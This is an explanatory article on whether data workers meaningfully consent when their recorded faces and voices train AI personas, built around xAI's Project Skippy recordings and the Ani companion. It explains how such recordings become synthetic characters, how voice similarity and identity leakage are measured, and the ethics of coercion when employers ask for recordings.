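# Consent by Data Workers Whose Faces and Voices Train AI Personas

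## The xAI recordings and the terms needed to discuss them

An AI persona is a character with a consistent face, voice or manner, such as an animated companion, a synthetic newsreader or the assistant on a bank's website. Developers often train personas on recordings of real people, because making a persona move and speak convincingly takes many examples. Companies pay data workers to supply them. A data worker is a person who earns money by producing, labeling or rating data for AI training, as an employee, a contractor or a contributor to an app that pays for recordings.

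The company normally asks the worker to sign a release, a document that permits another party to use a person's recordings or likeness. Likeness covers the features by which others recognize someone, mainly the face and voice, and sometimes the manner. Releases long predate AI. Fashion models and film extras routinely sign them and can usually picture what they are agreeing to. This is harder for workers whose recordings train an AI model, because the recordings may help shape a character who says and does things nobody recorded, in a product the company has not yet designed. Lawyers and ethicists have several tests for whether a signature on those terms amounts to consent. The tests come from fields that developed separately: privacy law, the law on commercial use of a person's identity, and the ethics of research on people.

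One case at xAI raises nearly all of the difficulties. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and it makes the chatbot Grok.

### Project Skippy

In April 2025 xAI asked its "AI tutors", the data workers who label and rate Grok's output, to film themselves for an internal effort called Project Skippy. More than 200 took part, Business Insider reported in July 2025. The tutors talked in pairs for 15 to 30 minutes. One played the host, standing in for the virtual assistant, and stayed still and properly framed. The other played the user and could move freely, as people do on a video call with a friend.

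xAI did not want polished footage. The engineer who introduced the project asked for background noise and sudden movements, on the reasoning that a model trained only on crisp video and audio would have a narrower range. The company also suggested topics. Some were harmless, such as whether the tutor preferred to shower in the morning or at night. Others were a good deal more personal: whether the tutor would date someone with children, or how the tutor secretly manipulated people. A tutor who kept to the list therefore gave an employer more than a moving face. The recordings could also hold opinions and admissions about private life, and these have nothing to do with how a mouth moves.

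The engineer told the tutors that their faces would never reach production, meaning the version of a product that customers use. But the form they signed gave xAI "perpetual" access to the data and allowed it to use their likeness in commercial products. In the same form, xAI promised not to create a "digital version of you".

The engineer's statement and the consent form do not flatly contradict each other. xAI could have sincerely planned what the engineer described at the meeting while its lawyers reserved much wider permission. It could then change the plan the following month and still have that permission. A tutor who relied on the engineer would expect the footage to stay inside the training process, but nothing in the reported wording of the form required xAI to keep it there.

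The promise about a "digital version" is also narrower than it may have sounded. In its ordinary sense, it excludes a digital replica, a computer-made face or voice recognizable as that of a particular real person. It does not obviously exclude a composite persona, which a model learns from many people and which is intended to resemble none of them. A court might read the wording differently. The practical difficulty for the tutors was that the informal assurance and the formal license differed in scope.

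### The Wall Street Journal's account

The Wall Street Journal returned to the recordings in November 2025, with more detail and a harsher picture. Its account was part of a long article on how Musk spends his time. Molla's *Ahead of Musk's pay package vote* explains that the article appeared just before Tesla's shareholders voted on his compensation. Much of the later coverage repeats a few sentences from the Journal article.

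According to a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*, a company lawyer told staff at an April meeting that xAI was developing avatars for Grok users to talk to. The lawyer said the company needed biometric data from employees to teach the avatars to act and appear like human beings in conversation. Biometric data means measurements of the body or voice that can identify a person, but legal definitions differ, and not all of them include a video of a face.

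The Journal's reporters also reviewed the license. Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data* quotes its central phrase, "a perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free license". "Perpetual" means that the license has no end date. "Sub-licensable" means that xAI could pass on its permission to use the material to third parties, such as other companies. "Non-exclusive" means that the tutors can still license their own faces elsewhere, and "royalty-free" means that they earn nothing further, however well a product sells.

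MediaPost reports that several tutors asked whether they could rescind their decision to share the data. The project leader didn't answer the question, saying only that anyone with concerns was "welcome to reach out" to the contacts listed on a slide. Gizmodo reports that nobody at the meeting told employees whether they could opt out. The difference between the accounts matters because declining to be filmed and withdrawing permission already given are separate requests. Gizmodo also reports that employees were asked to sign before the meeting, so at least some tutors may have been asking about withdrawal.

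A week later, xAI sent the tutors a note saying that they would "actively participate in gathering or providing data", including audio recordings and video sessions, and that such data was "a job requirement to advance xAI's mission".

This is hard to reconcile with Business Insider's report that several workers opted out. They may have done so before the note arrived, or xAI may have announced a requirement that it didn't enforce against everyone, but both explanations are guesses. A tutor deciding whether to sign would probably have known more about the requirement than about the refusals.

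### Ani

In July 2025, about three months after the meeting, xAI released its first two companions. The better known is Ani, a young woman in the style of Japanese anime whom users can ask to flirt, change into lingerie or talk explicitly about sex. xAI specified her temperament in its instructions to the model, which Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin obtained for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation. The instructions include "You expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and a direction to be extremely jealous. MediaPost, again following the Journal, credits Ani with raising Grok's user numbers and X's premium subscriptions.

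In July, Business Insider found it unclear whether the tutors' recordings had helped to make Ani. By November, the Journal was reporting that employees had been "compelled to turn over their biometric data" to train avatars, including Ani. The Journal's report deserves more weight on the general purpose of the data, because it rests on what a company lawyer told staff about avatars. The evidence about Ani in particular is weaker. No public technical account traces the footage to that character, and nobody can check by eye because Ani is a cartoon who looks like none of the tutors. The footage could still have supplied her timing, expression and the small movements of a listener.

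The Daily Beast's *Musk Ordered Staff to Hand Over Biometric Data* quotes the Journal on some tutors who, after supplying data for the avatars, "were put off by how sexual Ani's replies were". Their discomfort comes from having helped make something they might have refused to work on had they known what it was, and it does not depend on anyone being able to recognize them.

xAI did warn its staff about sexual material that spring, but in a different document and for a different purpose. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained a waiver in which members of the human data team, which oversees the tutors, acknowledged that their work would expose them to sexual, violent and disturbing content. Agreeing to look at such content is not the same as agreeing to lend one's face and voice to a character that produces it. None of the published accounts establishes that the tutors in Project Skippy knew, when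 they signed, that a companion like Ani was coming.

### What xAI's job advertisements add

The meeting and the form are known only through reporters, but xAI's public recruitment advertisements support the Journal's account of the note. One of them, *AI Tutor (Full-Time)*, offers a remote post at $35 to $65 an hour and describes recording audio and taking part in video sessions as "a fundamental part of the role". Its wording on participation and on the "job requirement" matches the reported note almost word for word, so the company evidently had a standard text. The advertisement adds that all work is "done for hire and owned by xAI".

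The same clauses appear in advertisements for jobs that would not seem to require workers' faces. xAI's *AI Quant Tutor*, which seeks people with graduate degrees or professional experience in quantitative finance, contains them, and xAI's *Tutor*, a posting for specialists in competition mathematics, includes a slightly softer version. Another xAI advertisement for a full-time AI tutor describes labeling and writing but does not mention recording. Neither version of the full-time advertisement is dated, so it is unclear whether the tutors of April 2025 knew that the job included filming when they took it or learned of it afterwards. That difference directly affects how freely they agreed.

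The advertisements also said that xAI would not hire tutors living in Illinois or Wyoming. xAI's *AI Tutor*, updated on February 4, 2025, shows that this exclusion was in place before Project Skippy. xAI gave no reason for it. Legal caution is one possible reason, because Illinois has a biometric privacy statute under which individuals can sue companies. But Wyoming has no comparable statute, so the exclusion may have had another cause.

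The post was temporary and expected to last about six months. According to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, xAI laid off at least 500 members of its data annotation team on September 12, 2025, five months after the recordings. It cut off their access to company systems immediately and paid them until their contracts ended on November 30. It is unknown how many of them had been recorded for Project Skippy, but xAI kept a license with no end date from any who had been. SpaceX bought xAI soon afterwards.

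### What remains unknown

Several facts that would change one's view of the case are unknown. Nobody has published the whole form, so the phrases that reporters quoted may have been qualified in the full text. It is also unclear how many tutors declined and what happened to those who did, which models trained on the footage, whether xAI has passed any of it to another company, and whether xAI still holds the original files.

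xAI has done little to fill these gaps. The reply it gave to press inquiries about the Journal's story was "Legacy Media Lies". Gizmodo attributes the words to a spokesperson, but The Daily Beast received them within seconds as an automated response, so they hardly count as a denial of anything in particular.

No lawsuit by the tutors over the recordings has come to light either, so their consent has not been publicly tested in court. Two other suits are loosely related. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company for wrongful dismissal, but Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a dispute over Kim's safety warnings, not over the use of anyone's face. In October 2026 Cesar Padilla, an Illinois resident, brought a proposed class action alleging that Grok had collected faceprints from uploaded selfies without written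 consent. Padilla is a user of the chatbot, not a worker, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026).

### Employees, app contributors and commissioned performers

Project Skippy is an example of the employee arrangement. The worker already draws a wage, the recording is one task among others, and the person asking for it also controls the job. The employer may want much more than faces. *'It will inherit your thoughts'* (Hong, 2026) describes a SpaceX meeting in August 2026 at which Musk told the whole workforce that Grok would learn from the "sum total" of the company's information, including employees' contributions. "So in a way, it will be trained on you," Musk said. SpaceX has not said which information it will use. Hong also reports that Meta began capturing employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots in April 2026 to train AI agents, and that about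 1,600 employees signed a petition against it. Neither program is known to be building a persona, but both show that employers now regard the ordinary conduct of their staff as training data.

App contributors have a looser relationship with the company. They download an app or join an online platform, accept its standard terms and upload speech or video for a small payment. They have no manager to displease and can stop at any time. But they also have no meeting where they can ask questions and no realistic chance of changing the terms. The company that trains on their recordings may be one of the platform's customers, and they may never learn its name.

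Actors and voice artists who record for AI companies are commissioned performers. They are paid for a session under a contract that they or an agent may be able to negotiate. They know the client is buying their likeness, and the client often wants the persona to look or sound like them. This resemblance makes misuse easier to spot, but also costlier for the performer, because a synthetic copy can compete with them for work.

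Jobs do not always fit just one of these descriptions. SpaceXAI's *AI Tutor* (2026), an August advertisement for speakers of Igbo, a language of Nigeria, offers tutor roles as full-time, part-time or contract work. It calls for "high-quality voice recordings" and lists voice acting among the preferred experience. The pay is $35 to $45 an hour for candidates in the United States. Someone who takes the job on contract is an independent worker who does a performer's task and is paid a tutor's hourly rate.

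### The four parts of valid consent

A signed release is evidence of consent, but consent also depends on information, comprehension, voluntariness and scope. The Belmont Report of 1979, a founding statement of American research ethics, names the first three. European data protection law adds the fourth by requiring that consent be specific to a purpose.

Information concerns what the company discloses. A worker deciding whether to be filmed would want to know what kind of persona the footage may train, who else may receive it and how long the company will keep it. According to the Journal, the xAI tutors learned that the recordings were for avatars. It is less clear whether they learned that one avatar would be a sexual companion, a fact that plainly mattered most to some of them.

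A company can disclose everything about how it will use people's data and still leave them without understanding it. The word "sub-licensable" is accurate, but most signatories learn very little from it. The technical side is harder still. A promise that their faces will not appear in a product means little to people who don't know what else a model might take from a video. Even educated workers may not understand what they are agreeing to. AI tutors work with language models for a living, and they still had to ask at the meeting how the terms affected them.

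Whether consent is voluntary depends on the consequences of refusing. An app contributor who refuses loses a few dollars, while a tutor who refuses after reading that recordings are a job requirement has to wonder whether they will keep the job. People disagree about whether an employee can ever freely agree to such a request, and the answer may differ between a salaried engineer and someone on a six-month contract.

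A defined scope limits the purposes for which the company may use the data, how long it may use it, and who may handle it. Using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for is called secondary use, and the scope determines which secondary uses the original agreement covers. The xAI form contained at least one limit, the promise about a "digital version", alongside a license with no limits of time or territory. The scope can be inadequate even when the other conditions for consent are met. If xAI had told the tutors all it knew in April 2025, and every one of them had understood it and could have refused without penalty, they would still have been licensing their faces for products that nobody at the company had thought of yet.

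## How recordings become a synthetic face or voice

xAI has not explained what it did with the Project Skippy footage. According to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, a lead engineer told the tutors that it would help give Grok a face, and the project manager said that the data would later go into "human avatars". That leaves open what happens to any one tutor's features. From the same half hour of video, a company could build a character who looks exactly like the tutor, a cartoon who only nods like the tutor, or a program that reads other people's expressions and has no face at all.

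Meta has published a much fuller account of a similar project. Its contractors filmed 4,284 people talking in pairs between June 2024 and May 2025, and *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi et al., 2025) describes how the company turned the footage into virtual characters. xAI may have worked differently, but most systems of this kind use the same basic steps.

### From the camera to the character

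Meta's participants met for one-hour sessions, usually in the same room. They wore microphones, and cameras filmed them at 30 frames a second. Each received a separate prompt, such as to tell a story about being criticized unfairly. Meta hired actors with improvisation skills for encounters too rare or too unpleasant to ask of ordinary people.

Companies film people in pairs because a convincing character has to listen as well as talk. A model trained on monologues has no examples of when listeners nod or how they smile back. *Face-to-Face* (2026) uses 70 hours of exchanges from Jimmy Fallon's talk show to train a synthetic host that reacts to a guest, though with only modest gains so far. xAI similarly paired a host with a user.

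Next, the company cleans and labels the recordings. Meta's software removed each speaker's voice from the other's microphone and produced a transcript with the timing of every word. Human reviewers sampled 30-second clips, while AI models checked the full transcripts and video. If any of these checks flagged personal or offensive material, Meta discarded the whole interaction, which removed several hundred hours in total. For some of the footage, participants described what they had been feeling at particular moments, and outside annotators gave their own guesses. About half of the participants also filled in a personality questionnaire. A company may therefore hold information about a person's emotions and personality as well as recordings of their face and voice.

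Software then turns each frame into numbers, a step called feature extraction. Meta used 137 numbers for the face: 128 for the expression and nine for the position and angle of the head and body. One minute of video yields nearly 250,000 numbers. For the body, Meta recorded joint angles but gave everyone the same standard shape. A company could delete the video at this point and still have a detailed record of how someone moves.

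Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Meta's method takes a real sequence of movements, x, and mixes it with random noise, ε. Leaving out a tiny constant, the mixture is

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real movement). The model has to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, which is x − ε, and each error leads to a small correction of its parameters. After many such corrections, it can start from fresh noise and the sound of a new conversation and arrive at movements that nobody performed.

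To generate a character, Meta combines three models. A language model supplies the speech, the motion model supplies matching movements, and a third model renders them as video. The third model takes the character's appearance from a single still picture, which need not show anyone whose movements Meta recorded.

### Four uses for the same recording

"Training on your data" can describe several quite different activities, and the risk to the worker varies with each.

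A company may use the recordings to train a model to recognize expressions. The finished model takes in a stranger's face and outputs a label or a score, such as how tense the person looks. The output doesn't include the worker's face, so the company can easily keep a promise that workers' faces will never reach production.

Teaching a model to speak or move in general is a larger task. *PilotTTS* (2026) reports training a speech generator on about 200,000 hours of audio, which it calls modest compared with some competitors. One person's half hour makes little difference in a collection of that size, and the company has no particular interest in reproducing it. Testing would be needed to find out whether the model reproduces some of it anyway.

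To fine-tune a model on one person, a company takes a general model and continues training it on that person's recordings until the output resembles them. Meta's most realistic avatars require a separate model for each actor, trained on about 30,000 frames from a rig of 512 cameras. Performers know when they are being recorded this way, and those who agree to it presumably expect to see a digital double of themselves.

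Cloning from a short sample requires no training on the worker. A user gives an already trained model a few seconds of speech or a photograph, along with the words to be spoken, and the model imitates the sample without any change to its parameters. A promise not to train on a recording therefore does not stop anyone who has the file from cloning the worker's face or voice.

In *Grok's New Face*, Tangermann quotes an xAI worker who asked, "Could my face be used to say something I never said?" This is technically possible with just one clear frame of the worker's video. The only barriers are the company's rules, the contract and the law.

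### How software compares two voices

Software compares voices using speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represent how a voice sounds. A neural network produces these lists. Its developers train it on recordings of many speakers so that two clips of the same person give similar lists even when the words differ.

One can picture each list as an arrow pointing in some direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows, a and b, agree in direction:

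cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. A verification system, such as one a bank might use to check callers, declares a match when the score passes a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold based on how many false matches they will accept. At a strict setting, perhaps one in 10,000 comparisons between different people will pass by mistake.

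Developers of speech generators grade their clones with the same measure, as *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) explains. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which network produced it, and 0.75 does not mean "75% the same voice". *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports average scores of 0.944, 0.866 and 0.766 from three verification networks for the same set of cloned voices. If a release promised that no synthetic voice would score above 0.8 against the worker's own, whether the company kept that promise could depend on which network it chose.

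### When a composite matches nobody

Companies that want a composite persona often say that they blend many people together. Workers may reasonably take this to mean that nobody could identify them, which is sometimes true. The invented example below uses three numbers per voice instead of hundreds.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have very different voices, with the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The system counts two voices as a match if their similarity is at least 0.70. An equal blend is the average of the embeddings, (0.333, 0.333, 0.333), which has a length of 0.577. Its similarity to each of the three voices is 0.333 divided by 0.577, or about 0.58, so it matches none of them.

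If the company gives Ada a weight of 80% and the others 10% each, the blend scores 0.98 against Ada. A blend with equal weights can also match her closely. Suppose instead that Ada's voice lies between the other two, with Ada at (1, 0, 0), Ben at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and Cleo at (0.6, −0.8, 0). Ben's 0.8 and Cleo's −0.8 cancel out, so the average points in exactly the same direction as Ada's voice.

| Invented blend | Similarity to Ada | To Ben | To Cleo | Matches at 0.70 |
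|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different voices, equal shares | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | Nobody |
| The same voices, 80% Ada | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Ada |
| Ada's voice between the others, equal shares | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Ada |

In the last case the company could truthfully tell Ada that she supplied only a third of the voice. She would still hear herself.

Blending more people's voices usually makes the result less similar to each of them, but the effect is smaller if they already sound alike. A company creating an AI companion might record only young women with the same accent. If every pair of their voices had a similarity score of 0.5, an equal blend of 200 would score about 0.71 against each contributor. It would score about the same against a woman the company had never recorded, if her voice resembled the others to the same degree. A match with the blend is therefore poor evidence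 that a particular person's voice was used to make it.

Speech generators don't necessarily compute a plain average, so experiments are a better guide than arithmetic to whether a blended voice still matches its contributors. *Voice Morphing* (2023) first showed that a voice made by averaging two embeddings could pass as both speakers. Krishnamurthy and Rattani ran a harder test in *VoxMorph* (2026), using 500 randomly chosen same-sex pairs. With a minute or two of audio per speaker and a strict threshold, 67.8% of their blended voices matched both contributors. When they used a plain average in the same system, the figure fell to 34.8%.

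They also tested the 2023 method on their random pairs. At the strict threshold, only 2.6% of its voices matched even one contributor, so nearly all counted as composites that matched no contributor. At a looser threshold, which lets through one false match in a hundred, 89.4% of the same voices matched at least one. A company's claim that its composite matches no worker is therefore incomplete unless the company also gives the threshold.

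These blends each combined two people, while Project Skippy had more than 200, so the results should not be read as estimates for a persona made from many people. They do show that blending alone does not guarantee anonymity.

### How little audio a clone needs

According to Krishnamurthy and Rattani, the 2023 method for blending voices needed over 30 minutes of speech from each person and eight to ten hours of training for each blended voice. Their own system needs five seconds of speech and no retraining. Even the shortest Skippy conversations contain about 15 minutes of speech, 180 times as much.

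A five-second sample can be enough because the general model has already learned how speech works from thousands of other people. The sample only has to specify which voice to produce. *PilotTTS* separates the stable character of a voice from the speaker's style of delivery and takes both from the sample.

A system can clone a voice without a transcript of the sample. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.700 for English clones made without a transcript, and 0.715 with one. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (November 2026) reports scores of roughly 0.73 to 0.80 without a transcript in languages as different as Czech, Hebrew and Malay. Speech recognition software also made fewer mistakes with its Czech clones than with the real Czech recordings. The technology may therefore already be able to clone the voices of people who record in less widely spoken languages, such as xAI's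 Igbo tutors.

### One person's movements on another's face

Faces allow a separation that matters a great deal for cartoon characters. Animators often describe an expression with blendshapes, which Castro, Hanisch and colleagues, in *FacialMotionID* (2025), explain clearly. A digital face has a neutral shape and a set of extreme poses, such as the mouth pulled fully to the right. Each pose has a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how far the face moves toward it. *REFA* (2026), a system for virtual reality headsets, uses 53 poses:

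face = neutral + b₁(pose₁ − neutral) + … + b₅₃(pose₅₃ − neutral)

Each character has its own set of poses, and the weights, b₁ to b₅₃, change from frame to frame. Suppose a tutor half-smiles and raises an eyebrow, and the software records 0.5 for the smile and 0.8 for the eyebrow. An artist has already drawn the cartoon's full smile and raised eyebrow. When the software applies the tutor's weights to those poses, the cartoon half-smiles at the same moment and speed as the tutor.

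*Blendshapes GHUM* (2023), from Google, needs only an ordinary phone camera to obtain 52 weights more than 30 times a second. *RegHead* (2026) creates such poses for non-human heads, including small movements of the eyelids and mouth. Ani could therefore reproduce a tutor's gestures, or gestures that a model learned from many tutors, without showing any part of a tutor's face.

The same separation works for photographic faces. *Loki* (2026) describes a performer's face with separate groups of numbers for identity, expression and pose. It then combines the performer's expression and pose with another person's appearance, taken from a still picture. The system builds on a general image model and needed less than two hours of training video.

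In practice, though, a performer's movements are rarely separated cleanly from their identity. *X-NeMo* (2025), which also animates portraits with another person's movements, identifies "identity leakage" as a key problem of earlier methods. *FixTalk* (2025) shows that this leakage makes the output face drift toward the shape of the performer's face. *IM-Animation* (2026) reduces the problem but acknowledges that its expression features may still depend on who supplied them. At Meta, Agrawal and colleagues found that "moderate identity information" persisted in their expression codes, and they had to train an extra model before those codes would drive a realistic avatar properly. A company's assurance that it will use "only your movements" is therefore an approximation, and possibly a poor one for photographic characters.

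### Movement can identify people too

Even a perfect separation would not make the worker anonymous, because people move in characteristic ways. Castro and colleagues recorded 116 people in three types of headset, in up to three sessions about a week apart. The participants recited nursery rhymes and acted out happiness, anger and fear. The researchers kept only the abstract data that animates an avatar, not video. From this data they re-identified participants with up to 98% balanced accuracy, which weights each person equally, and inferred emotional states with up to 86%.

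People are harder to identify by their facial movements in natural conversation. In *Investigating Identity Signals in Conversational Facial Dynamics via Disentangled Expression Features* (2025), Chapariniya, Vuillecard and colleagues took video calls among 1,429 people and kept only expression and jaw movement. Their model identified the right person 61% of the time from clips of up to 30 seconds, compared with less than 0.1% for random guessing. Accuracy was about 95% when the training and test clips came from the same call, but only 51% when they came from different calls. The 51% figure is more relevant to a worker who wonders whether a former employer's avatar could be traced back to them. Lighting and camera angle probably account for some of the higher accuracy within a call, because they can distort the software's estimate of an expression.

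Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues, in *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026), looked at finished synthetic videos and tried to tell who was driving the face. Their method treats each frame as a fixed appearance, a, plus a changing movement, μ. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the appearance:

(a + μ₂) − (a + μ₁) = μ₂ − μ₁

What remains depends mainly on the driver. The method scored 0.877 with clips of about 2.6 seconds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The test covered 35 people who were not in the model's training data.

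People can also recognize individuals from facial motion alone. The same paper cites older psychological experiments in which viewers did this with heads that all looked the same. A friend might conceivably recognize a tutor's way of listening in a cartoon character.

All of these experiments transfer one person's movements directly to a screen. A model trained on 200 tutors instead generates new movements, and none of these studies measures how much of any one tutor's manner survives in them. Most habits would probably disappear. A tutor would have more reason to worry if their recordings made up a large part of the data or if the company based a character on them.

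### Real faces in synthetic datasets

The closest evidence on what survives training comes from synthetic face datasets, which researchers make to train facial recognition systems without using photographs of real people. But the image generators that produce these datasets were trained on real faces, and such generators sometimes memorize, reproducing particular training examples instead of general patterns.

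Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024), tested six of these datasets. They turned every synthetic face and every training photograph into an embedding, compared all possible pairs by cosine similarity and examined the 1,500 closest pairs for each dataset. They found convincing copies of real people in all six, some showing the same person in a new pose or different lighting. DCFace contained such copies even though its makers had already removed images that were too close to the originals.

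At a strict threshold, nearly every synthetic face matched somebody in the training data. This second finding was more alarming than the first but has held up less well. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel warned against reading too much into it because some of the matches were children, whom the software easily confuses, and some pictures contained no face. They published only examples that several observers had agreed on.

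Their caution was justified. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues repeated this kind of test on nine synthetic datasets with five recognition systems. All or nearly all of the synthetic faces matched people in two large photograph collections, even when the generator had never used the collection. Almost any face will closely resemble another in a large enough collection. The results depended heavily on the recognition system. One system matched 0.3% of the faces in a dataset called HyperFace to a celebrity collection, while another matched 97.4%.

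Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested whether synthetic faces resemble real people more closely than real people resemble one another. On their scale, 50 means that the synthetic faces are no closer, and a higher score indicates leakage. When the researchers compared whole identities, three datasets scored above 50: IDNet (57.1), SFace2 (68.5) and CemiFace (93.3). *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), an earlier survey, had found synthetic images in IDNet, Vec2Face and IDiff-Face that looked much like real ones. The new study did not include Vec2Face. It detected leakage in IDNet but not in IDiff-Face, although a dataset with a low average score can still contain individual copies.

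Each set of 55 images in CemiFace included five real photographs, but its score stayed near 89 without them. Borsukiewicz and colleagues traced the leakage more to the real faces that guided the generator to create each identity than to the photographs it was trained on. If this holds for personas, a worker whose picture is the starting point for a character is at greater risk than one whose video is in the training data.

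The results are fairly reassuring for everyone else. The ten real photographs closest to a synthetic face usually came from six to eight people, and in most datasets fewer than 5% of the synthetic faces were dominated by a single person. But these results summarize thousands of faces, and a company releasing one companion would have to check that particular face. The generators also learned from far larger groups than the Skippy tutors. One common source, CASIA-WebFace, contains more than 10,000 people. Leakage may well be worse in a group of 200, though these experiments did not vary the number of people.

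Traces of real photographs can also persist where no face is visible. In *Have I Seen You?* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues studied recognition systems trained only on synthetic faces. They identified the synthetic training dataset in every case, and the collection of real photographs behind it in 54.5% of cases. Their method identifies collections rather than individual people, but it could in principle help workers show that a company had used their group's recordings, if they had access to the model and the data.

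The developer of a speech generator would need to run the same kind of check, comparing each new voice with every voice in the training data and with voices from outside it. Cloning scores can't replace this check because they measure how well a system copies someone on purpose.

### What a worker would need to be told

To disclose all this, a company would need to state which of the four uses it intends and whether anyone may use the recording as a sample for cloning. "We will use your video to train avatars" answers neither question. The company would not need to explain cosine similarity, because people understand a sentence like "We can make a copy of your voice from any five seconds of this recording."

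The worker should also know what the company will keep. The company can keep embeddings and movement data after deleting the video, and both can be used to identify a person. Deleting the files does not by itself remove what a trained model has learned from them.

If the company plans a composite, it is useful for workers to know roughly how many people will contribute, whether they were chosen because they look or sound alike, and whether anyone's recordings will count for more than the rest. The company should say whether it will compare the finished character with each contributor before release, what software and threshold it will use, and what it will do if it finds a match. Such a test would give the worker something definite to rely on, though it would not settle whether the character legally counts as the worker's likeness.

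Workers also need to be told that a character can use their gestures without showing their face. As reported, the xAI engineer's assurance that faces would never reach production concerned appearance. A tutor could have believed that assurance, and xAI could have kept it, while still using the tutor's smile and timing in a cartoon character.

On the day of filming, the company may not have chosen a character, or even a method. It can tell workers so, and ask for their consent again once it has chosen.

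## Whether an employee can freely agree

Even if a company explains in plain language what it plans to do with a recording, its employees may have little choice, because the person asking also controls their pay. Philosophers and research ethicists distinguish three ways such a request can go wrong. Coercion gets agreement through a threat. Undue inducement gets it through an offer so attractive that people accept against their better judgment. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone, who may have agreed freely. A company can end coercion by withdrawing the threat. The other two are harder to fix together, because higher pay makes exploitation less likely but undue inducement more likely.

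### Telling a threat from an offer

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), which shaped the modern debate, holds roughly that one person coerces another by threatening to make an option worse, so that the other gives it up. On this account, a mugger coerces his victim, but an employer does not coerce a stranger by offering them a job. Most 20th-century theorists also tied coercion to threats, according to *Coercive Wage Offers*, though some have argued that offers can be coercive.

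To call an option "worse", one needs a baseline, some other situation to compare it with. Hillel Steiner proposed a simple method in 1975, which compares how desirable three outcomes are to the person: accepting the proposal (a), refusing it (b), and whatever would have happened if nobody had proposed anything (n). *Coercive Offers* sets out Steiner's criteria:

- offer: a > b = n
- threat: n > a > b
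- "throffer", a mixture of the two: a > n > b

Maya, an invented employee, values her job at 10 points. Licensing her face to the company would take away 3 points, losing the job would leave her with 2, and a bonus would add 4.

| Invented proposal | Sign (a) | Refuse (b) | No proposal (n) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign or lose the job | 7 | 2 | 10 | Threat |
| Sign for a bonus | 11 | 10 | 10 | Offer |
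| Sign for a bonus or lose the job | 11 | 2 | 10 | Throffer |
| Sign to renew an expired contract | 7 | 2 | 2 | Offer |

If Maya's contract has expired, she faces the same outcomes as when the company threatens her job: 7 if she signs and 2 if she refuses. But the company doesn't owe her a new contract, so it takes nothing away by declining to renew. An employer of temporary staff could therefore turn a threat into an offer by waiting a few months for their contracts to expire.

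*Coercive Offers* rejects Steiner's criteria because people sometimes receive offers they don't want. If the bonus were worth only 1 point, signing would leave Maya with 8 and refusing with 10, yet the company would still have made her an offer. That problem is fairly easy to fix, but choosing the baseline is harder. For Nozick, the baseline is the normal or morally expected course of events. According to the lecture notes *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises prices also makes customers worse off than they normally are, but is only making a poorer offer. An employer who adds a recording duty could likewise argue that the job is still available, only on worse terms.

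Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) offers a way to answer the employer. Under his test, which *Payment in challenge studies* applies to medical research, a proposal is coercive only if it threatens to leave someone worse off than they would otherwise be and they have no reasonable alternative to complying. He judges "worse off" mainly against what the person has a right to. A customer has no right to last year's prices, but it is debatable whether Maya has a right to keep her job on the old terms. Most American employers may legally dismiss staff for almost any reason, but that doesn't make it fair to use dismissal to get the use of someone's face. If Maya is still doing the work the company hired her to do, she has a good moral claim to go on doing it, so telling her to sign or leave is a threat.

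Whether the threat coerces an employee also depends on her alternatives. An engineer with two other job offers can walk away, but a colleague who hears the same threat from the same manager may have to sign if she has rent due and no other offers.

Maya's case is a plain example of exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject calls exploitation harmful when it leaves the victim worse off than before, and Maya drops from 10 points to 7. Undue inducement doesn't describe the case well, because she gains nothing she didn't already have.

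### Signing to stay on good terms with a manager

Suppose instead that Maya's manager asks for volunteers and doesn't mention any penalty. *Compensation of subjects for participation in biomedical research in resource-limited settings* quotes the Belmont Report's definition of coercion, which requires an overt and intentional threat of harm, so a friendly request doesn't qualify. But the Belmont Report also warns against pressure from people in authority, especially where they could impose sanctions, and a manager could impose many.

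Maya has to guess. If she thinks that losing her manager's goodwill would eventually cost her the job, a refusal puts 8 points at risk, while signing costs 3 for certain. With p as the probability that refusing would cost her the job, she does better to sign whenever

8p > 3, or p > 37.5%.

Maya's manager may be someone who would never hold a refusal against anyone, but Maya can't know that, so she may sign just as she would for a vindictive manager. Nozick accepted that an insincere threat coerces if it succeeds, even though the person was in fact free to refuse. xAI's note to the tutors about a "job requirement" could therefore have coerced them even if xAI never intended to enforce it.

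A company can reduce the pressure on employees to agree, without changing what it asks for, by having someone outside the management chain collect the forms and not tell managers who refused. This works for a release signed in private, but it works badly when colleagues film one another during working hours, because everybody notices who is missing.

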